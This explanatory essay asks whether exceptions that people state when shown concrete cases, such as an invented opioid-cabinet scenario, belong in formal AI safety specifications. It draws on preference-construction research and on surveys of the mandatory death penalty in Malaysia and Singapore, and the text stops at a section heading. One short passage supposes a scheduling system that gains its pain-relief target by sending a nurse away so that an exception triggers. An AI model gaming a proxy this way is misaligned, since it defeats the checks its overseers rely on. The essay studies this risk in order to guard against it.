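# Rules and Vivid Cases: Are Exceptions Elicited by Concrete Cases Stable Enough to Write into a Safety Specification?

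## What it means for a case to reveal an exception

A safety specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what an AI system must never do or must always ensure. Its writers must decide when its rules should not apply, and a common way to find out is to ask people. People often agree with a general rule when they read it on its own, then read a vignette, a short description of one concrete situation, and say the rule should not apply there. The vignette seems to have revealed an exception, which is a condition under which a rule's usual requirement does not apply. But answers to vignettes can depend on a name or a turn of phrase, and an engineer who writes such an answer into a specification makes it binding on every later case.

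In an invented example, a hospital keeps its opioids in a computer-controlled cabinet, which must never release a dose without a second nurse's confirmation. A respondent reads that rule and agrees with it, which is a rule endorsement. The respondent then reads about Maria, who is in severe pain. One nurse is with her, and the only other nurse is twenty minutes away. The respondent answers that the cabinet should release the dose now, which is a case verdict that conflicts with the rule. Should the hospital change the specification?

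### Specifications and verifiers

That question matters a great deal in guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) divides the work among three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it fails to. For the cabinet, the world model would cover the lock, the staff badges and the software that sends commands to the drawer. The verifier would show that no sequence of swipes and commands can open the drawer without a second confirmation.

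The check is narrow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines it as deciding whether a plan π, which is a sequence of actions, satisfies a safety property φ. The cabinet's φ could be G(release → confirmed), where G means "at every moment", so whenever the cabinet releases a dose, a second nurse has confirmed it. The formula doesn't include pain or the hospital's reason for wanting a second nurse. A plan that leaves Maria waiting for twenty minutes satisfies it, as does a plan that never releases an opioid to anyone.

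An author can therefore make two kinds of mistake that the verifier won't catch. If the author leaves out an exception that the hospital would want, the verifier certifies a cabinet that stays shut in front of Maria. If the author adds one that the hospital would not want, such as "unless the patient reports severe pain", the verifier certifies a cabinet that hands out unchecked opioids every night. The proof is valid in both cases. Dantas and colleagues call the result false assurance, meaning that an unsafe plan passes verification. On one benchmark in their survey, GPT-4o wrote planning problems that were valid in form 96.1% of the time but correct in meaning only 24.8% of the time. These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they show how large the gap between valid form and correct meaning can be. Even a perfect translation would preserve a mistake that the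 author made before the translation started.

Exceptions carry a further risk when a capable system can exploit them. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a measurable stand-in for a concept such as harm may track it well in normal conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises for the stand-in. Suppose the cabinet may open on one nurse's word whenever the second nurse is more than fifteen minutes away, and the software that assigns nurses to wards has a target for fast pain relief. The software can meet its target by sending the second nurse that far away.

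In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications people write, and the assumptions around them, as AI systems take over more of the proving. The programme wants tools that help people put tacit requirements into words and show them edge cases to inspect.

### Rules that hold by default

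Most rules that people live by are defeasible, meaning that they hold by default but a stated condition can override them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew attention to this in 1949. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains that a judge may find that no contract exists, even though the agreement meets the standard definition of one, because some exceptional circumstance defeats the claim. A single penguin refutes the strict generalization "all birds fly" but is only an exception to the default rule "birds fly".

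In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. If the cabinet must wait for a second nurse before every opioid release, it must wait tonight, even if the second nurse is twenty minutes away. If the rule is defeasible, learning that the nurse is twenty minutes away can cancel the conclusion that the cabinet must wait.

Some evidence suggests that people treat even an explicit policy this way. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes experiments in which people decided whether to depart from a stated policy, for instance by buying flour that cost a cent more than a friend's price limit. They refused less often when the breach was smaller. So a respondent who agrees with "never release a dose without confirmation" may have agreed to something closer to "never, within reason". The engineer's formula, G(release → confirmed), is much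 stricter, and some of the conflict over Maria may come from that difference.

Holton reports in *The Exception Proves the Rule* that Hart thought it was impossible to list all the exceptions to legal rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about scientific laws, since some exceptional cases have not come up yet and people may be unable to imagine them. Early AI researchers met a similar difficulty, called the qualification problem, when they tried to state everything that has to be true for an action to succeed. John McCarthy's answer was to let a program assume that a situation contains nothing unusual beyond what its information requires. That is sensible for a puzzle about crossing a river, but less reassuring for giving out medication, where the patient may be unusual in a way the program's information doesn't show.

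Formal languages can express rules with exceptions. According to Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, L4, a language for encoding law, can handle the usual pattern of legal drafting, in which separate "unless" and "except where" clauses follow a general rule. But someone still has to write those clauses, using conditions that the cabinet's sensors and records can check.

### Why designers show people cases

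Part of what a specification needs exists only in people's heads. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across sources that include regulations, incident reports and "implicit human expectations". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for discovering loopholes in specifications among its priorities.

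Asking people to list their expectations works poorly, and the usual explanation is that people recognise things better than they recall them. *Exploring How to Use Scenarios to Discover Requirements* (Seyff, Maiden and colleagues, 2009) describes software built on that idea. It takes the normal steps of a task, such as turning an aircraft around at an airport, and uses a database of more than 40 kinds of abnormal behaviour and states to add "what if" questions to each step. Staff then only have to recognise which of these could happen and whether the design handles them.

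Alexander (2000), in *Scenario-Driven Search for Exceptions*, measured the effect with 17 engineers on training courses. Each engineer read a list of requirements for a household burglar alarm and wrote down possible exceptions. The group then broke the use of the alarm into steps, and each engineer asked at every step what could go wrong. On average, each engineer found 3.5 plausible exceptions from the list and 7.6 from the steps. Eight other engineers who skipped the list did at least as well on the steps, so practice on the list does not explain the gain. Repeating the question at every step may explain some of it.

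Before Alexander removed the implausible, irrelevant and duplicate entries, the averages were 4.2 without scenarios and 13.2 with them. Stepping through scenarios doubled the number of useful entries, but it also raised the share of rejects from roughly one in six to more than two in five. Alexander could sort the entries because an exception in that study was an event, such as a burglar cutting the telephone line, and engineers can check whether a telephone line is exposed. Maria's vignette elicits a judgment about what ought to happen. The fact that people recognise possible events better than they recall them does not guarantee that they would stand by a judgment they reached when prompted.

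An unexpected case also does not always change people's minds. In *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), participants set their own access policies and then read short vignettes about situations at the edges of those policies. The vignettes included cases they had not anticipated. Five participants changed nothing because the vignettes confirmed what they had intended, and several others saw a risk and accepted it.

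Who picks the cases also matters. The tool in *PolicyCraft* (2024) can ask a language model for cases that illustrate a policy or for cases that reveal its flaws. A model asked for flaws will probably find some case against even a sound policy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the more neutral approach of having an AI system generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. For the cabinet, that would mean Maria's case and many others where "never" and "never, unless" give different results, including some where the unchecked dose is wrong.

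### Three explanations of the gap

The respondent endorsed the rule and then wanted Maria's dose released. One explanation is that the vignette supplied a relevant fact the rule's author had overlooked, which is that on some nights no second nurse is at hand. In that case the exception is a real discovery, and the specification should probably contain some version of it. A researcher can test this explanation by adding to the general question that the ward sometimes has one nurse for twenty minutes, leaving Maria out, and checking whether people still endorse "never". If they don't, the fact was enough to change their answer without Maria's case.

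Even so, the verdict on Maria does not settle which exception to write. The condition might be severe pain, a twenty-minute wait, or a colleague's absence for any reason. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the same gap in methods that align AI systems through examples. Cases can act as fixed points that give a rule its meaning, but current methods provide no way to tell how a system will extend them to the next case.

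It also matters how the new fact defeats the rule. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which support the opposite conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which remove the usual support for the original one. He was writing about reasons for belief, but the distinction also applies to rules. If a pharmacist had already checked and sealed Maria's dose, the second nurse would have little left to catch, and the reason for the rule would no longer apply. Her pain doesn't make an unchecked dose any less likely to be wrong, so the hospital needs numbers to weigh the pain against the risk of error.

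The vignette's wording may instead have changed the respondent's answer. It names Maria and mentions her pain, but leaves out everyone the second check protects, such as the patient who would have received ten times the right dose. If the respondent would answer "wait" about "a patient in bed 4" and would not accept the name as a reason for the difference, then the difference is an artifact of presentation, and an engineer who added the exception would be building that artifact into the cabinet. The respondent's endorsement of the rule may not be their real opinion either, because the wording "Never release a dose without confirmation" leaves out the patients who wait. The hospital should ask again, describing both groups of patients. Until it does, the verdict on Maria gives it no good reason to add the exception.

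The respondent may also have had no settled view. Few people outside hospitals have thought about who should confirm an opioid dose, and someone without an opinion can still tick a box. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A constructed preference is similar, but the respondent forms it while answering, from whatever considerations the question makes prominent. Psychologists have long disputed how many preferences are constructed this way. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often preferences begin with a prompt. Its participants used software with on-screen marks that invited a reaction, and they attributed 63% of 169 rated preferences to seeing the mark rather than to something already on their minds. Those preferences were about software, though, and a preference that begins with a prompt may still last.

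If the respondent had no view, neither answer is evidence of what people want from the cabinet. The hospital then has to decide on other grounds, such as its error records and the judgment of staff accountable for the result, and it should not cite the survey in favour of either version. In practice, respondents will probably differ. One may learn something from the vignette while another reacts to the name, and the totals count both as "release".

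### Four senses of "stable"

It would help to know whether the verdict on Maria is stable, but the word covers at least four properties.

| Sense of "stable" | What it would mean in Maria's case |
|---|---|
| Over time | The respondent reads the same vignette some weeks later and gives the same answer. |
| Across presentations | The answer stays the same when the patient has no name, or when "wait" comes before "release" in the list of options. |
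| Between case and rule | The respondent also accepts a general rule that lets the cabinet release doses in cases like Maria's. |
| Under reflection | The respondent keeps the answer with the relevant facts and comparisons in view, including patients whom an unchecked dose would harm. |

A judgment that a person keeps under reflection is a considered judgment. The programme that Ammann directs aims for stability in this sense, with specifications close to what affected publics "would endorse on reflection". This sense is the hardest to observe, because a study ends long before a respondent has run out of things to consider. Researchers mostly measure the other three, and a verdict can do well on one of them and badly on another.

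Suppose a respondent answers "release" about Maria in March and again in May, and both times answers "wait" about an unnamed patient with the same pain and the same absent nurse. Response stability, the share of a person's repeated answers to one case that match that person's most frequent answer, is 100% for each wording. Response stability therefore can't be used to distinguish a consistent bias from a conviction.

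Another respondent would release the dose however the case is worded, but rejects the general rule that one nurse is enough whenever the second is more than fifteen minutes away. Both answers could stay the same for years. They might also be consistent, if the respondent thinks a nurse should be able to break the two-nurse rule in an emergency and justify it afterwards. A specification can allow for this with a logged override, but a questionnaire that offers only "release" and "wait" would not detect this view.

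Agreement between a rule and a verdict on a case doesn't prove that someone has reflected, either. Someone who notices the conflict can remove it in a minute by amending the rule to fit Maria's case. Suppose that person then learns how often the second nurse on this ward catches a serious dosing error, and goes back to "never". The amended rule and the verdict agreed, but the person gave up both after learning one relevant fact.

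The reverse also happens. A nurse new to the ward answers "release" one week and "wait" the next because she has never thought about the question. She then spends a day reading the hospital's incident reports, settles on a narrow exception for patients whose dose a pharmacist has already checked, and keeps to it after colleagues argue against it. A researcher who had excluded inconsistent respondents after the second week would have missed the exception she settled on.

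## Whether preferences exist before the question is asked

A vignette about Maria can measure a respondent's view only if the respondent has one. Economists have traditionally assumed that people rank their options before anyone asks, and that every fair way of asking brings out the same ranking. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) calls this assumption invariance and compares it to weighing. Two objects keep their order of weight whether someone puts them on opposite pans of a balance or weighs each separately on a sliding scale. If preferences worked like weights, choosing between two options and putting a value on each would always rank them the same way.

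### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets on which they expected the two methods to disagree. One pair was:

- **P bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **$ bet:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets have almost the same average payout, $3.95 for the P bet (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1) and $3.94 for the $ bet (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair. About an hour later they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the P bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 asked more for the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite switch was rare, and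 83% of the students never made it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards, usually too little. The price of the P bet needs hardly any adjustment from $4, but the price of the $ bet has to come down a long way from $16. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. The more the $ bet could lose compared with the P bet, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes was correlated with prices (0.55) but not with choices (−0.03).

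Careless answers also produce mismatches, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out how much carelessness could explain. They assumed that people truly prefer the P bet with the same probability p in both tasks, but sometimes misreport, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. The mix of answers in the first experiment would then require p(1 − p) to equal 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

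In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money and made every decision three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenters then pressed those eleven to change their minds, and six did so after a little persuasion. Three held out until they saw how an experimenter could repeatedly profit by selling them the $ bet at their own high price, swapping it for the P bet they preferred, and buying that back at their own lower price. Two refused to change their answers, insisting that both reflected how they felt.

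### Slovic's conclusion

Economists tried hard to explain away preference reversals. Slovic recounts that David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections to the earlier experiments, designed their own to address them, and still found many reversals.

The pattern also appears outside gambling. In a highway-safety problem that Slovic describes, programme X saved more lives than programme Y but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked X. Other groups saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Anyone who put X's cost below its actual $55 million implied that X was not worth the money. Only 4% favoured X according to these answers. Slovic's explanation is that choosing encourages people to go by the most important attribute, which gives them a reason they can defend, while filling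 in a number makes them trade lives against dollars.

Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences while answering, rather than reading them off a "master list". The claim covers options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, as the opioid cabinet is to most respondents. It allows that people may have settled tastes in everyday matters. Slovic still saw some value in constructed answers. He and two colleagues had argued that designers of environmental value surveys should help respondents build a defensible answer instead of trying to uncover an existing one.

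### No opinion, or too many

Political scientists encountered the problem in surveys that asked the same people the same question twice. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give two typical examples from 1980, one about getting along with Russia and one about government services. When asked again six months later, only 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance.

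In 1964, Philip Converse attributed unstable survey answers to non-attitudes, arguing that people without a view politely pick an option almost at random. Other scholars replied that people do hold stable attitudes but that vague survey questions measure them poorly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises Converse's concern about the judgments used to train AI models.

Zaller and Feldman thought both explanations missed something. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would allow communist reporters into the United States, but 73% said so after first answering a question about letting American reporters into Russia. Random answering can't account for support nearly doubling, and calling the difference measurement error doesn't explain it. Other researchers had found that effects of this kind also occur among well-informed people.

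In their own account, most people are ambivalent. They have considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind, including those the questionnaire has just brought up. One man Jennifer Hochschild interviewed at length could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes because his opinions conflicted. He thought most of the rich were undeserving, but he was also angry at people who refused to work.

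An invented example shows how much this can explain. Suppose a respondent has ten considerations about the cabinet, six for waiting and four for releasing the dose. Three come to mind at random, and the respondent gives the answer that most of them favor. The respondent will answer "release" one time in three, and two separate interviews will agree only 56% of the time. Now suppose a vignette about Maria guarantees that one of the three is her pain, which is among the four for releasing. The chance of "release" rises to 58%, so the respondent's usual answer changes from waiting to releasing, although the ten considerations are the same.

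The account probably does not fully apply to some people. In a later essay, Zaller accepted that his model of opinion overlooks attitudes that are harder to shape. A nurse who once saw a tenfold overdose may think of it without being prompted.

### Numbers that mean little on their own

Some considerations don't affect an answer even when the question states them. One of the students in the 1971 experiment told Lichtenstein and Slovic that the $ bet's worth had changed when it appeared alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". In 1996 Christopher Hsee proposed the evaluability hypothesis to explain a broader class of such cases. It holds that people can use an attribute only if they have some idea whether its value is good or bad. If that is hard to judge in isolation, the attribute has little influence in separate evaluation, when people see one option at a time. It gains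 weight in joint evaluation, when they can use the other option as a standard.

Hsee's best-known example uses two second-hand music dictionaries. One has 10,000 entries and looks new, and the other has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who each saw only one dictionary valued the intact one more, while people who saw both valued the one with more entries more highly.

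Like the torn cover, severe pain is something people know is bad without a comparison. Suppose the vignette adds that the second nurse catches an error in one dose out of every 400. Most readers won't know whether that makes the check indispensable or a formality. When they compare it with a ward where the figure is one in 40,000, they start to give it weight. But joint evaluation is not necessarily the better guide. When dictionaries are compared side by side, 20,000 entries looks decisive even to someone who will look up thirty words a year.

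### One person, two answers

Slovic and two colleagues, Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath, developed models in which the trade-off between attributes depends on the kind of response. A simple version, with invented numbers, fits the cabinet. A respondent scores each option from 0 to 10 on relief for the patient at hand and on protection against dosing errors. The option's total is

w × relief + (1 − w) × protection,

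where w is the weight on relief, between 0 and 1. Releasing Maria's dose now scores 8 on relief and 3 on protection. Waiting scores 2 and 9.

| Question | Weight on relief (w) | Release now | Wait | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The general rule | 0.2 | 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.0 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6 | Wait |
| Maria's vignette | 0.7 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 | 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 | Release |

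The respondent endorses the rule but rejects applying it, without changing any belief about what either option would do. The answer reverses once w exceeds 0.5.

But someone whose weights never change can give the same pair of answers. Suppose w is 0.6 for both questions. In Maria's case, releasing scores 6.0 and waiting scores 4.8, so the respondent says "release". When they read the general rule, they picture an ordinary night with the second nurse two minutes away. Waiting then makes little difference to the patient and scores 7 on relief, which brings its total to 7.8, against 6.0 for releasing, so they endorse the rule.

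Adding the twenty-minute wait to the general question distinguishes the two people. The person with fixed weights switches to "release", while the other still answers "wait" if the general wording keeps w at 0.2. The model does not show whether 0.2 or 0.7 is the right weight. A weighted sum also does not fit a respondent who thinks one nurse must never act alone, whatever the pain, because that respondent is not trading relief against protection.

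### The case for discovery

Plott, who had helped test the reversals, drew a different lesson in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have coherent preferences but may not know them at first. They make mistakes on unfamiliar tasks and learn what they want "through a process of reflection and practice" (quoted in Tufano, *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, 2008). On this view, the students of 1971 made mistakes because they were new to pricing bets.

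Some of the evidence fits well. Slovic reports that two teams of economists finally eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) describe one of those results only as a reduction, and point out that the team got it by replacing individual pricing with a market of several people. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, describe studies in which people who had lost money through their own inconsistency were also more consistent about new bets, including imaginary ones whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. They changed mainly by lowering their prices for the $ bet. A study that Slovic co-wrote had already traced nearly two-thirds of reversals to overpricing of that bet. People named a price for it, then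 took a smaller sum in cash when offered the choice. That looks a lot like a mistake, and people who learn to avoid it have plausibly found out something about what they want.

Without the penalties, the evidence is weaker. Loomes and colleagues had 175 people buy and sell two bets in six-round auctions. The gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, as Plott would expect, but the number of people whose choice contradicted their selling prices went from 59 in the first round to 61 in the last. *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* (Braga, Humphrey and Starmer, 2009) found that a moderate amount of market experience removed the usual reversal and that more experience produced the opposite one.

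Practice can also make people agree without uncovering preferences they already had. Tufano paid 200 people to drink a mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, at prices set by 32 small markets. Everyone tasted the mixture first, and Tufano assigned them to markets at random. At the start, the average price people demanded did not differ significantly between markets. By the sixth round, differences between markets accounted for 57% of the variation in prices, up from 17%, because people had moved towards the price in their own market. Braga and colleagues found little sign of such copying in their auctions, so it does not always happen. Still, if a panel discusses Maria for six sessions and ends up unanimous, its members may have reached a considered judgment, or they may just have moved towards each other's views.

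*Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts a more basic objection that Kahneman made to Plott. Plott used economics to explain people's consistent choices and psychology only to explain their mistakes. Kahneman compared this to studying eyesight by explaining only the illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, whatever makes respondents attend to Maria's pain may also make them notice a real defect in the rule. A researcher therefore can't assume that respondents' endorsement of the rule is sound and that their verdict on the case is what needs explaining.

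Kahneman also came to defend a position between construction and discovery. He held that people build their answers on the spot but often feel that one of two conflicting answers is closer to who they are. Hochschild's interviewee may show why, since his values seem fairly steady while his answer wavers. On this view, stable values guide the answers people construct, and those answers are stable wherever the values settle the question. Sugden doubts that people's sense of a true self is as consistent as this view requires.

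Whether people discover their preferences on moral questions depends heavily on feedback. A trader who overprices a bet soon finds out, but a member of the public who answers "release" about Maria never learns whether the dose was right. So even if Plott is right about markets, the public is a poor source of discovered preferences about opioid cabinets, and experienced ward staff are a better one.

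### What each theory predicts

| Theory | Repeating the question | Rewording it | Comparing side by side | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed preferences | Answers can be steady if the question stays the same | Answers shift in a predictable direction | Answers shift, since comparing is another way of asking | People may settle, but where they settle depends on the procedure |
| Non-attitudes | Answers vary almost at random | No consistent shift | No consistent shift | People may form a first opinion, which earlier answers don't predict |
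| Sampled considerations | Answers vary around a person's usual leaning | Answers move towards whatever the wording brings to mind | Answers move towards the person's overall balance if both sides come to mind | Answers become steadier, except in people who are evenly torn |
| Evaluability | No change while people see one option at a time | Answers shift if the wording makes a number easier to judge | Hard-to-judge attributes gain weight | Little change unless people find a standard of comparison |
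| Discovered preferences | Errors shrink with practice and feedback | Effects of wording fade with experience | People spot mistakes and correct them | People end up with the same answer wherever they started |
| Construction from stable values | Answers may vary while values hold steady | Answers shift most where values conflict | People can often say which answer is more their own | People settle where their values decide the matter and stay stuck where they don't |

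Repeating the questions separates these theories less well than one might expect. Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of one interview shows a student choosing the P bet over the $ bet three times out of three. The same student priced the P bet at 400 points every time and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. These answers do not look random, yet in every round the student put a higher price on the bet they had turned down.

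Changing the order of the questions can reveal more. Kahneman told Sugden about an informal study in which people imagined arriving at a theatre and finding they had lost either their ticket or the same amount in cash. People who considered the lost ticket first often said they would not buy another, then changed their answer after considering the lost cash. People who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket and kept that answer. Both groups ended up willing to buy a ticket, which suggests that this answer was more their own. But when Kahneman's respondents saw that they had judged the same disease programmes differently depending on whether the description counted lives saved or lives lost, they were dumbfounded and had no preference left. A hospital could run the same test by showing half its respondents the rule first and half Maria's case first, then showing everyone both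 of their answers and asking which they want to keep.

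## Surveys that compare support for a rule with verdicts on cases under it

In late 2012, Malaysian law required a death sentence for murder, for trafficking more than a set weight of drugs, and for firing a gun with intent to kill or hurt during certain other crimes. Interviewers asked 1,535 Malaysians about this rule and then about cases it covered. Hood (2013), in *The Death Penalty in Malaysia*, reports that 866 respondents (56%) wanted the death sentence to stay mandatory for murder. Only 117 of those 866 chose death for all three of the murderers they then judged.

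Roger Hood, an Oxford criminologist, designed the survey for the Death Penalty Project, a London organisation that hoped the findings would help to change the law. Interviewers first read out the law, explaining that it applied to "everyone without exception" and left the judge no choice. For each crime, respondents could choose to keep the sentence mandatory, let the judge decide, or abolish the death penalty. The 56% therefore rejected an option that allowed exceptions, which 35% chose.

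Hood then used twelve short cases, all carrying a mandatory death sentence. Each respondent judged six of them: three murders, two drug offences and one firearms offence. The murders came in pairs, with one version worse than the other, and each half of the sample (761 and 774 people) saw one version of each. Interviewers told people that the offender had been sentenced to death and asked what penalty they preferred or thought the person deserved.

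Chan, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Public Opinion on the Death Penalty in Singapore*, asked 1,500 Singaporeans nearly the same questions in 2016. The table gives, for each murder, the percentage who chose death. "Supporters" are people who had backed a mandatory death sentence for murder.

| Murder case | Malaysia, everyone | Malaysia, supporters | Malaysia, others | Singapore, everyone | Singapore, supporters |
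|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber with two earlier prison terms shoots a shopkeeper | 65 | 78 | 48 | 64 | 79 |
| Robber with no record shoots a shopkeeper | 57 | 73 | 37 | 52 | 70 |
| Man with a violent record shoots a rival drug dealer over a debt | 57 | 65 | 46 | 57 | 73 |
| Woman poisons her husband to live with her lover | 43 | 53 | 29 | 51 | 66 |
| Man of 19 shoots a drug dealer on an older man's orders | 22 | 28 | 13 | 28 | 41 |
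| Woman poisons a husband who has abused her for years | 14 | 18 | 8 | 17 | 23 |

### Which figures to compare

In the Malaysian survey, 19 of the 1,535 people interviewed (1.2%) chose death in all six of their cases. The fair comparison is with the 12% who backed a mandatory death sentence for every crime on the list, since the 56% concerned murder alone. For murder, the 56% should be compared with the 117 consistent supporters, who were 8% of everyone interviewed. Another 643 supporters chose death once or twice, and 106 never chose it.

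Hood also contrasts the verdicts with the 91% who supported the death penalty for murder in some form. That contrast shows much less, because more than a third of the 91% wanted judges to decide, and a person who wants that can spare all three murderers without contradiction.

In a Singapore survey, 47% of respondents backed a mandatory death sentence for intentional murder. About a quarter of these supporters, or 12% of the whole sample, chose death in all three murder cases. Chan and colleagues also report that 5% chose death in all six cases, but their summary gives this as a share of the supporters and their main text gives it as a share of all respondents.

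"Death in every case" gets harder to meet as the number of cases grows. Among Singaporean supporters of each mandatory penalty, 25% chose death in all three murder cases, 31% in both drug cases and 50% in the single firearms case. These figures differ partly because more cases give more chances to depart from the rule. Someone who follows the rule nine times out of ten will follow it in one case 90% of the time, in all of three cases 73% of the time and in all of six cases 53% of the time. But occasional slips can't explain the Malaysian result. To bring the figure for three murder cases down to 14%, supporters would have to depart from the rule almost half the time.

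The pattern found for the death penalty also appears with three-strikes laws, which impose a life sentence on people convicted of a third serious crime. Applegate, Cullen and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing Public Support for Three-Strikes-and-You're-Out Laws*, analysed 237 replies from residents of Cincinnati, Ohio. About 88% supported such a law, but only about 17% chose life when they sentenced a specific offender. Applegate and colleagues concluded that people would accept a law that covered only the most serious offenders and let courts apply it flexibly.

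Malaysia's Parliament has since given judges discretion over whether to impose the death penalty. It abolished the mandatory death penalty for 11 offences in 2023, according to The Star's *Two laws passed under Anwar's leadership to reform death penalty* (2026). Aliran's *The report is out. Now act on it* (2026) credits a government committee's 2020 study with laying the groundwork. Judges can still impose death sentences, including for drug offences, and they don't always agree on when to do so. The Star's *Ex-soldier escapes gallows, apex court commutes sentence to 40 years' jail* (2026) reports a 2–1 decision to spare a man who had murdered his nine-year-old daughter. Singapore's survey gave similar results, but the country executed 19 people for drug offences in the first nine months of 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Southeast Asia* (2026).

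### What support for the rule does predict

Answers to the general question seem to have measured how severe people are, though they were a poor measure of whether people would accept a law with no exceptions. In every murder case in the table, Malaysians who had backed the mandatory sentence were more likely to choose death than those who had not, often about twice as likely. If their support had been a non-attitude, it would not have predicted their verdicts.

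A study of child support found a closer fit. Ellman, Braver and MacCoun (2012), in *Abstract Principles and Concrete Cases in Intuitive Lawmaking*, surveyed people waiting for jury service. Participants rated their agreement with twenty statements about how to set child support payments, and also set dollar amounts for particular families. The statements reduced to four underlying principles, and participants' views on three of them helped explain the pattern of amounts they set.

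In earlier work, the same three researchers had noticed that people differed widely in the amount they first named but adjusted it in an orderly way as the parents' incomes changed. The first amounts looked arbitrary, but the later study traced part of the difference between them to disagreement about principles.

These principles fit better partly because they are matters of degree. Someone who thinks the richer parent should pay more can hold to that in every case, because it doesn't specify an amount. "Everyone convicted of murder must die" determines the answer in every case, so a single lenient verdict contradicts it. Rules in a safety specification are usually absolute in the same way. When people agree with "never release a dose without confirmation", they may mean that they care a lot about dosing errors. A survey could show that this concern predicts their verdicts without showing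 that they accept a rule without exceptions.

The wording of a rule can also produce odd answers before anyone has seen a case. The Malaysian interviewers listed the weight of each drug that triggered a death sentence and explained that the more harmful drugs had lower limits. Support for the mandatory sentence still rose with the weight, from 25% for 15 grams of heroin to 44% for 1,000 grams of opium. Hood suggests that people either missed the reason for the limits or disagreed with it. The evaluability hypothesis plausibly explains why people might have missed it. Few people know how much harm 15 grams of heroin can do, but anyone can see that 1,000 is more than 15. In Singapore, support hardly differed between drugs.

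### How a gap can arise without inconsistency

The cases contain facts that the rule leaves out. Two of the murderers poisoned their husbands, one to be with a lover and the other after years of abuse. Different people judged the two women, and in Malaysia 43% chose death for the first and 14% for the second. *Is Public Opinion a Justifiable Reason Not to Abolish the Death Penalty?* (Hood, 2018) reports less support for executing the abused wife in all four countries where surveys used this pair, with drops from 61% to 10% in Trinidad and from 27% to 13% in China. Asked for the main reason for their sentence in her case, 42% of Malaysians cited mitigating circumstances or the chance of reform, and 40% said death was excessive. They evidently accept the abuse as a reason, so this difference is not a presentation artifact. Someone who supported the mandatory sentence without thinking of such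 women, and then spared one, has discovered an exception.

Some of the added facts raise doubt about whether the offender was guilty at all. In all four drug cases, the offender had an innocent explanation. One said that a man she met on holiday had asked her to carry the suitcase, and another that someone else had left the cannabis at his house. Only 9% chose death for the woman with the suitcase. A person who doubts that she knew about the heroin can spare her and still believe that every real trafficker should die. Malaysians' support for the death penalty for drug trafficking fell from about 75% to 26% when interviewers asked them to suppose that innocent people had sometimes been executed. None of the murderers denied the killing, so the murder cases are better evidence about exceptions.

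What an offender deserves can also differ from what the law should require. Among Malaysian supporters of the mandatory sentence for murder, 32% gave deterrence as their main reason, and 15% said that judges vary and everyone should be treated equally. Either group could think that the abused wife deserves prison and still want a law that makes no exception for her, because they expect exceptions to weaken the deterrent or to let judges treat similar people differently. The contradiction is much clearer for the 47% whose main reason was that there are no excuses and every murderer deserves to die. In Singapore, 62% of supporters put deterrence first and only 20% put what murderers deserve first, so more of the gap there between support for the rule and verdicts on cases could come from people whose views are consistent.

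A survey could check this by adding one question to each case, asking whether the law should let a judge spare this person. For the opioid cabinet, the matching question is whether it should be able to open for one nurse.

### Rules heard as claims about typical cases

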